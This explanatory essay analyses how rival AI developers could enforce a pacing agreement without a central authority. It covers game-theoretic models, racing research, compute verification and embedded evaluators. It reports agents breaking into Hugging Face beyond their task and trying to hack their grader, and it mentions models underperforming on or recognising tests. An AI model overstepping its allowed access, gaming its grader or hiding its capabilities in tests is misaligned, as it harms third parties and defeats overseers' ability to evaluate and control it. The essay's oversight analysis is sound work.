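# Designing enforcement rules for rival AI developers when no central authority can compel them

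## The problem: an agreement among rivals with nobody to enforce it

A pacing agreement is an agreement among AI developers that limits how fast they build more capable AI or sets the safeguards they must use while building it. A breach is any action that the agreement forbids, such as an undeclared training run. Most agreements between companies depend on a court or regulator that can penalize a party for breaking its word, whether or not that party consents. A central enforcer is a body that has this power over every party to the agreement and can detect breaches.

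The developers of the most capable AI models have no central enforcer. A national law could create one for a single country's companies, but developers compete across borders. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists rivalry at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same reporters that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic". Enforcement rules therefore have to make each developer better off keeping the agreement than secretly breaking it.

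### The position in December 2026

The current debate began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models. Under his plan, outside evaluators would have the same access as employees at each leading developer, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page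 commitment to internal controls and outside audits. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Officials and signatories met again on 3 December and set the first dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

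On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary steps to five principles for legislation, but still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same day, OpenAI called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and for developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the proposal. Amodei argues that only law will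 secure wide compliance, whereas OpenAI does not explain what should happen to a company that breaks the rules, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out.

### Two kinds of interdependence

Developers are interdependent because they compete for the same customers, investors and skilled staff. These go to whoever leads, so a developer that slows down alone loses ground. WPXI cites Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". In its 30 November post, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company argued for shared standards, saying they keep cautious developers from falling behind.

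These are the companies' own accounts of what they lose by being cautious, and the companies have reason to make the loss look large. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its six-week delay, so investors may not have seen the delay as a loss. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

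Developers also depend on one another for safety, because an accident at one can harm the rest. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei still urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He also warned that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, but this is one executive's forecast and goes well beyond what happened in July.

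An accident at one developer may harm the others, even without any technical link between them, if it reduces public trust in the whole industry or brings tighter regulation. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives a precedent from nuclear power, where the American industry created and paid for a private body to evaluate every operator's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island. Lawmakers may also treat AI developers as a group. In September 2026, as Berkowitz reported, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which would bind careful and careless developers alike.

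### Why a developer that wants the agreement may still break it

Imagine five developers, A to E, that have signed a pacing agreement. If all five keep it, each earns 10 units per quarter. A breach earns the developer that commits it 6 extra units. It also costs each of the other four 3 units: 2 because they lose ground in the competition and 1 because the risk of a shared accident rises. The numbers are purely illustrative. Developer A's earnings then depend on its own choice and on how many of the others breach:

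| | None of the others breach | One does | Two do | Three do | All four do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| **A breaches** | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

In every column A earns 6 more by breaching. B, C, D and E face the same table, so if each considers only its own earnings in a single quarter, all five breach and each earns 4 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither confessed. The group's total falls from 50 units when everyone complies to 44 after a single breach and 20 when everyone breaches.

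In the table, a developer can sincerely prefer everyone slowing down (10) to everyone racing (4) and still gain by breaching the agreement. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose their statements as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that incumbents shape to suit themselves. But in the table, a developer that keeps to the slower pace while its four rivals race gets −2, against 4 if it races too. A sincere developer would therefore decline to go first, as would an insincere one, so a refusal would not show whether the companies were sincere.

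The developers' situation may be milder than a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI described companies that would each prefer to develop safely but believe they can't, because others might beat them to market. That description also fits what game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose the extra accident risk to A itself were so large that breaching alone earned it only 9. A would then keep the agreement as long as it expected the others to do so, and the developers would need confidence in one another more than penalties. Anthropic's delay is some evidence of an assurance game, since the company made it without a matching promise from any rival, but the evidence is weak because the delay is short and the company's smaller-scale research continues. A careful designer therefore plans for the dilemma, because rules built for it will also hold in an assurance game, whereas rules that rely on confidence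 alone fail in a dilemma.

### How repeated dealing can make compliance pay

The argument changes if the five developers face the same choice every quarter, because each can then base its conduct on what the others did in earlier quarters. Suppose they agree that after any breach all five will return to unrestricted development, a response called reversion. Reversion normally lasts for a set time, but the calculation is simplest if it is permanent.

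A now has to weigh one quarter's gain against everything that follows. How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next quarter's payoff today, including the chance that the competition continues. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Breaching brings 16 at once and 4 in every later quarter, which adds up to 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Compliance pays at least as well when

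10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, compliance is worth 100 and a breach 52. At 0.4 the order reverses, with about 16.7 for compliance and 18.7 for a breach. No outside authority appears anywhere in the calculation. The only penalty is the loss of the agreement itself.

The discount factor may be lower in AI than in an ordinary industry. If developers believe that one of them will soon gain a lead nobody can close, they may expect never to receive next quarter's payoff under the agreement. If each developer values a guaranteed payoff next quarter at 0.98 of the same payoff now, and there is a 30% chance each quarter that someone wins the race outright, the discount factor is 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69, and the agreement holds. At a 50% chance, the factor falls to 0.49, just under the threshold. A known final quarter would be even worse.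 Nobody can punish a breach in the last quarter, so everyone would breach then. Developers would therefore have no reason to comply in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first.

Repetition also changes what makes an agreement stable. OpenAI lists "low exposure", a small loss to each company when another cuts corners, among the conditions that favour cooperation. That is plausible where companies cut corners for fear of being left behind. Under reversion, however, low exposure makes cooperation harder to sustain, because the threat is the harm developers do to one another when they all race. If each breach reduced the others' payoffs by 2 units instead of 3, each developer would receive 8 in a general race, and the agreement would need a discount factor of at least 0.75.

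Even if the developers are patient, compliance is only one possible outcome. If each expects the others to breach, each does best to breach too, and the race continues indefinitely. The threat of permanent reversion may also not be credible, because after a breach the five could cancel the punishment and go back to earning 10 each. A developer that foresees this has little to fear from breaching. Game theorists would say that permanent reversion, as described here, is not renegotiation-proof, because the parties would jointly prefer to cancel it when the time comes to carry it out.

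### Two families of answer, and what opacity does to them

Some answers use collective sanctions, which penalize every member of a group because one member breached. Reversion is a collective sanction that the members carry out themselves. An outside party can also impose one. For instance, a regulator might tighten the rules for all five developers after one of them breaches, expecting them to start watching each other.

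The other family consists of locally generated sanctions, which the parties themselves create and apply to a developer that breaches the agreement. In a peer sanction, one developer penalises another at its own expense, perhaps by ending a profitable partnership. In a pooled sanction, a fund or body that the members pay for in advance applies the penalty. Peer sanctions are open to second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the compliance that punishment produces while others bear the expense of punishing. If B gives up 2 units to bring A back into line, then C, D and E each recover the 3 units they were losing to A's breach and give up nothing. Each developer would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, and a breach can go unpunished even when everyone knows about it.

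Developers often will not know that a rival has breached the agreement. The calculation for repeated dealing assumed that all five see a breach in the quarter in which it happens, but outsiders cannot see whether, when or how a developer is training a model. Anthropic, for example, announced its delay publicly, yet Tech Trenches, a personal blog, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. The blogger does believe that some date moved, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders check what developers are doing, but the commentator thezvi writes that developers have not yet given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI says it is making major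 safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards.

Opacity weakens both families of sanction, in different ways. A collective sanction requires knowing only that somebody breached, which makes it attractive when outsiders can see little. But a false alarm, raised when nobody has breached, then punishes everyone. In the example, the five developers together lose 30 units in each quarter of mistaken reversion. A peer or pooled sanction spares the developers that complied but requires proof of who breached, and a developer that wrongly accuses a rival may provoke retaliation. Both families depend on the detection probability, the chance that an alarm is raised in a given period when someone has breached. If that chance is small, even a harsh penalty may not deter anyone.

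Enforcement also depends on the response window, which is the time the other parties have to act on a secret breach before its effect becomes irreversible. If a hidden training run can give A a lasting lead before B to E find out, their threat to resume racing does little to deter A.

### The designer's decisions

The designer of an enforcement rule has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

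1. How much is a breach worth, and how large must the penalty be to outweigh it?
2. What can outsiders see of a training run, and on which visible facts should the rule rest?
3. Should a breach send the whole group back to the race?
4. Should an outside party penalise the group so that its members police each other?
5. Should developers penalise one another, directly or through a body they fund in advance?
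6. How severe should penalties be, how long should they last, and when should the parties forgive?
7. Why would a developer join, and does competition law allow the arrangement?
8. How does the draft rule compare with existing proposals?

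## How much a breach is worth and how large the penalty must be

In the five-developer example, a breach brings A 6 extra units for one quarter, and permanent reversion then costs it 6 units in every later quarter. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the other four always notice a breach by the end of the quarter, those later losses are worth 6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 54 units today, nine times the gain. A designer can put other estimates into the same condition. A developer keeps the agreement if

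gain from a breach ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (quarterly payoff under the agreement − quarterly payoff in a race).

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) gives an equivalent condition based on a 1986 theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin. With the example's payoffs, it yields the same minimum discount factor of 1/2.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the gain could rise from 6 to 54 before A would prefer to breach. A designer needs a margin like this because A knows better than anyone else what a secret training run is worth to it, and because an undetected breach brings no penalty.

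### When a breach could win the race

The calculation so far assumes that A will still be competing with the others when the penalty arrives. But a secret run might give A a lead so large that the contest is over. Suppose this happens with probability q, and that winning is worth W units today, on top of the 16 that A earns in the quarter of the breach. No later penalty can reach A if it wins. If it fails to win, reversion leaves it with 4 units a quarter from the next quarter on, which is worth 36 today. A therefore keeps the agreement only if

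16 + qW + (1 − q) × 36 ≤ 100.

If q is 0.1, compliance holds as long as W is at most 516, slightly more than the agreement is worth to all five developers together. If q is 0.3, the limit falls to 196, about twice what the agreement is worth to A alone.

A harsher penalty can raise these limits, but it only affects a breacher that fails to win. After the quarter of the breach, A's future under the agreement would have been worth 90. If a failed breach costs A an amount L out of that future, deterrence requires

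L ≥ (6 + q(W − 90))/(1 − q).

Reversion supplies a loss of 54. The table compares this with the loss needed when the prize is worth 300.

| Chance that a breach wins | Largest prize at which reversion still deters | Loss needed if the prize is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 6 |
| 0.1 | 516 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 196 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 132 | 222 |

With a 30% chance of winning, the necessary loss is more than the 90 units A could have earned by complying. Even shutting A out of the market for good would not be enough, so the penalty would also have to take something A already owns, such as a deposit. The designer can instead try to lower q by shortening the time a secret run can continue before the others respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a longer delay before rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities makes deviating from a slow pace more attractive,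 because the firm can build a larger lead in the meantime.

Nobody has measured q or W for AI. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) conclude from a formal model that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. It is unclear whether AI is such a race. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a developer confident of winning may prefer the race to any agreement, but the winner may not take everything if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery spread it. In that case, a breach might still produce a lead, but W would be much smaller.

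### How shared catastrophe risk changes the temptation

A breach may also endanger the developer that commits it. Suppose a secret run has a probability h of causing a catastrophe that destroys everyone's future earnings, including any prize. A's condition becomes

16 + (1 − h)(qW + (1 − q) × 36) ≤ 100.

When q is 0.3, a catastrophe risk of 10% raises the largest deterrable prize from 196 to about 227, and a risk of 30% raises it to 316. The risk acts as an extra penalty that requires no enforcement. But A counts only its own losses, not the future earnings its four rivals would lose in the same catastrophe.

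Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much it matters that each lab neglects its rivals' losses. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common rule. Removing the contest for the commercial prize, while each lab still neglects its rivals' losses, closes over 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the neglect is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, its average share is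 44%.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked scenario, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed, which means the contest has to account for whatever the other forces leave unexplained. Still, the result suggests that a designer should not count on fear of catastrophe to replace penalties, and that reducing the prize may be at least as useful. Gan also finds that auditing safety without limiting speed, as the White House Accord does, doesn't change how much each lab gains by going faster.

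Fudenberg and Koh give shared risk a larger role. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing alone. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions and not on past conduct. If the risk is high, only a slow pace is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

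*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes almost everything. In such a race, a more severe catastrophe deters no one and widens the paper's "suicide region", the conditions under which developers deploy early even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off.

The two conclusions are compatible if a developer's restraint reduces the total risk in one situation but not in the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe each other and can pause in response, so a firm that holds back may get a safer world in return. A developer that expects a rival to go ahead regardless faces the risk of catastrophe either way, and waiting would also lose it the prize. In the example, a 10% risk each quarter would make A more careful if A caused it. If A could not affect that risk, it would make A less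 careful, because it would lower A's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 and so shrink the loss that reversion threatens from 54 to about 26.

*Strategic Preemption* also proposes windfall clauses, which commit a winner to share its gains. With a 30% chance of winning and a prize of 300, A would have to give up 104 units, or about a third of the prize, for reversion to deter it from a breach. But the clause also needs an enforcer, because a winner that no one can penalize may refuse to pay. The arrangement therefore works best if the others hold a stake in A before anyone wins.

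### Leaders and laggards

The example treats the five developers as identical, but real developers are at different stages, and the compliance condition has to hold for each one. At a discount factor of 0.9, reversion deters a gain of 6 only if a developer would earn at least 0.67 units a quarter less in a race than under the agreement. A laggard that the agreement locks into last place might earn no more by complying than by racing, in which case it would lose nothing from reversion, however long it lasted. A leader usually has more to lose, but it also starts closer to the finish, so its secret run may have a higher chance of winning.

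In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced firm. A follower that catches up raises its own profit without adding to the danger, so it races. The leader advances until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It similarly describes a frontrunner that may pause from a position of strength and a laggard tempted to cut corners.

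This suggests that a limit on the most advanced models would be easier to enforce than a freeze that holds all developers at their current level. Under a freeze, the laggard would have to give up progress that adds no shared risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In practice, a hurried laggard may well cause accidents of its own, so the case for letting it catch up depends on its using the same safeguards as the leader did.

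### When penalties do harm

Whether a breach deserves a penalty at all depends on how dangerous it is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most instead of calculating their best move. Two developers race to complete a number of development rounds and win a large prize. In each round, they also divide a smaller benefit from the products they already have. A developer that follows safety precautions pays a cost and advances one step per round. One that ignores them pays nothing and advances faster, but risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Han and colleagues compare three strategies:

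- always safe
- always unsafe
- conditionally safe, which begins safely and then copies what the other developer did in the previous round

In one of their main settings, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 safe rounds, the benefit per round is 4 and the safety cost is 1. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. If an unsafe developer has a 60% chance of a setback and nobody catches it, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

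| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but it disappears if the setback risk is much lower or much higher. When the prize is near and large, the developers are better off as a group being safe if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development. The reason is that two unsafe developers collect the prize s times as fast but keep it only if they avoid the setback. Safe behaviour spreads without outside help only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which makes three times as much in total, before adjusting for speed and risk. At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds create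 three regions:

| Region | Setback risk, two developers | Setback risk, five developers | Effect of penalties on unsafe development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | below 0.33 | below 0.33 | Harmful: speed is better for the group |
| Dilemma zone | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 | Useful: developers choose speed although safety is better for the group |
| Compliance zone | above 0.78 | above 0.94 | Unnecessary: developers choose safety anyway |

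The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one that ignores safety and wins. In the innovation zone, a penalty that forces everyone to be safe makes them poorer. At a setback risk of 20%, for instance, two unsafe developers earn about 62 each per round, while two safe ones earn 51. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) find that highly effective punishment causes this kind of over-regulation, while rewards for safe conduct do not. They suggest rewards where the risk is unclear and strong penalties where it is known to be high.

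"Harmful" here means harmful to the developers' own earnings, which is how the model measures welfare. In the 2019 paper, Han and colleagues also let one developer's setback destroy a rival's earnings, which changes the results little when the prize is near. But the model leaves out everyone outside the race. Counting harm to the public would shrink the innovation zone, perhaps to nothing for the most dangerous systems, and counting the public's gains from faster progress would enlarge it. A pacing agreement should therefore define a breach narrowly, so that penalties fall on dangerous training runs and not on ordinary product development.

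The type of penalty matters too. A developer that loses its product income in every round it gets caught being unsafe gives up at most 2.4 units a round against a safe rival, while the prize is worth an average of 150 units a round to it. Han and colleagues find that speed decides the outcome when the prize is near, and that penalties work by slowing the unsafe developer down. A fine on current revenue would therefore do little in such a race, but losing access to computing power might do a lot.

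When the prize is very distant, income per round matters more than the prize, safe strategies do well without help, and the probability of getting caught becomes important. The remaining dilemma also reverses, since developers may be more cautious than is good for them as a group where the risk is low. Closer monitoring makes this worse. A designer therefore needs to estimate how near the prize is before choosing a penalty.

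Several of the model's assumptions make its boundaries only a rough guide. It assumes that every developer competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds less unsafe development in networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because the simulations involve at least 100 players, while the leading developers are a handful of companies that all compete directly. Players may also respond to the same incentives in different ways. When *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared language models with people in a similar race, the language models adopted more extreme policies.

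### When the threat of a renewed race works

The conditionally safe strategy is a small-scale version of reversion, since a developer using it responds to unsafe development by developing unsafely too. Such strategies often sustain cooperation in ordinary repeated games, but they achieve almost nothing in Han and colleagues' model when the prize is near. An unsafe developer gains half a step in the opening round and keeps that lead to the end, even if its rival copies it from then on, so it is effectively certain to win unless a setback occurs.

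*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticises this evolutionary approach for leaving out the players' strategic choices. In its model, two states pursue a transformative AI and one starts ahead. Discoveries arrive at random, and nobody knows how many the goal requires, so the laggard always has some chance of overtaking. Research can also cause failures that harm both sides. The states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery. If either state breaks the deal, both abandon it permanently and do what they would have done without it, which may be an all-out race.

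Whether that threat sustains the deal depends on how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. In one worked case, the deal holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard breaks the deal because it has a good chance of winning a race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader breaks the deal because the laggard no longer poses much of a threat. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when the stakes of winning are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, but not so valuable that no deal can hold. If ordinary advances are worth less, a large gap prevents a race because the laggard either accepts a deal or gives up.

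Higher stakes can make the deal easier to sustain. In the worked case, cutting the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 makes the deal impossible, whatever the gap between the developers. The laggard would then willingly let the leader win, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race to keep sharing what it knows. A bigger prize gives the leader more to fear from a race it could lose. The decisive-lead calculation leaves this out by fixing the payoff from racing at 4, so in that calculation a bigger prize always makes compliance harder.

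Amodei estimates the gaps between developers in months, but the model measures them in discoveries, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The model also has only two players. With five developers, the gap may be suitable between A and B, too small between B and C, and too large between A and E. But the designer can influence how the gap changes once the agreement begins. Stafford and Trager find cases in which paying the laggard to stay out fails but sharing knowledge with it succeeds. If the leader only pays, it keeps pulling away until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this resumes racing while it still can. Sharing older discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader stops cooperating.

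## What can be seen of a training run, and what to base the rule on

Whether rivals can detect a breach in time to respond depends on when it happens. A model goes through several stages before the public can use it, and outsiders can see much more at some stages than at others.

### From chip purchase to release

A developer first needs many specialised chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

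Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only 15% of the total in specific facilities, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

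Satellites can identify large data centres by their cooling equipment if they use at least about 10 megawatts, the demand of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller sites have cooling equipment like that of hospitals and hotels, and their electricity use doesn't stand out either. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Deliberate concealment makes detection less reliable at any size.

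Hidden sites are probably a smaller problem for an agreement among five well-known companies than for a treaty between states. The greater difficulty is that a chip count shows only what a developer could do. A developer can use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research or pre-train a new model, and outsiders may not learn which until the company announces the result.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to recognise a training run from outside measurements such as power use if the operator is trying to mislead inspectors. They describe an alternative called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. Suppose an operator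 reports on 90 days of work by 50,000 chips, or 108 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run would take 20 million. If inspectors can confirm 95% of the register, the 5.4 million unexplained hours are too few for a breach, but if they can confirm only 80%, the remaining 21.6 million are enough.

Inspectors could check the register by re-running a sample of the declared jobs, but they would need a data centre that every party trusts not to leak secrets. They could also restrict the data connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not be used efficiently for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research in 2024, whereas inspectors could visit data centres and interview staff immediately.

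Whistleblowers are another source of information that requires no new technology. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. This protects the models from theft, but it probably also leaves fewer employees who could notice and report a breach of the rule.

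After pre-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make a model better at particular tasks. Outsiders can easily underestimate this stage, called post-training. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's measure of pre-training quality barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Inspectors may also have to look for smaller jobs, since one proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten survey sets its limit for post-training at a tenth of its limit for total training compute.

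A developer can then use the new model internally, including to help build the next one, with no visible sign outside the company. Anthropic is testing a rule to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to improve its successor, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. Only somebody with access to a developer's systems could check whether it had waited.

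The evidence becomes much more reliable at release, when anyone can test the model, but by then the developer may have been using it for months. The data OpenAI published in November included an unreleased model well ahead of its latest public one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could cover the stages that satellites and public tests miss. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to examine training as well as finished models, and to verify that a company follows the practices it claims to follow. How much they would improve detection depends on what they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

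OpenAI allowed little disclosure in its first trial of external evaluation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The evaluators could speak to some technical staff and examine internal code and documents, but only on company devices that stayed on the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals.

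The agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November go further. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and see unreleased models, saved copies from different points in training, and relevant training data. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and rivals could treat the refusal as a reason to investigate.

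Anthropic has given six METR researchers access roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company cannot block their reports, but may ask them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

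These arrangements mainly concern risks and safeguards, so a pacing agreement would need to add a duty to tell the other developers about a breach. It would also need evaluators who could report a breach without much loss to themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator with other business at stake might hesitate to report a breach, which would lower the probability of detection even if it had complete access.

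### What the rule could measure

A designer has to choose which facts count as a breach. Every choice would let some breaches through and produce some false alarms:

| Basis of the rule | Likely source of missed breaches | Likely source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | The developer omits a run, or better methods achieve more with less compute | A large run is harmless, or poor records leave chip time unexplained |
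| Audited facilities | Training takes place at a site the inspectors do not cover | Inspectors mistake ordinary work for a forbidden run |
| Evaluation results | The model does worse in the test than in real use | Test questions appeared in the training data, or a score near the limit varies by chance |
| Release dates | The developer uses a model internally and never releases it | An update to an old model looks like a new one |
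| Perplexity | Post-training adds capability without improving the score | The developer's data or way of dividing text produces an unusually good score |

Existing proposals most often base the rule on compute, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would impose audits and disclosure duties, not a ban, on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have large AI revenues or research budgets. Anthropic proposes to review the threshold at least once a year and eventually replace it with one based on capability, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the compute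 needed halved every year, then after three years a fixed limit would permit a model that had originally needed eight times the limit.

Inspectors who audit a facility and know what every chip in it is doing don't have to rely on the developer's declarations. But smaller computing jobs are harder to find, so audits also become less reliable as the threshold falls, especially if developers can spread one run across several sites.

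Evaluations come closer to measuring what the agreement is meant to limit. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could run an agreed test on a model without revealing either side's secrets to the other, although existing chips might not withstand an attack by a determined state. Ensuring that the test measures the right thing is harder. OpenAI expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make their results a less reliable guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

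Release dates are the easiest facts to agree on, but a rule based on them alone would give a developer a reason to keep its best models for internal use, where they are hardest to observe and may speed up its research.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a capability measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed, so a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%.

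In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared in models scoring below 0.8, and he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he cannot specify them. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. But he set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

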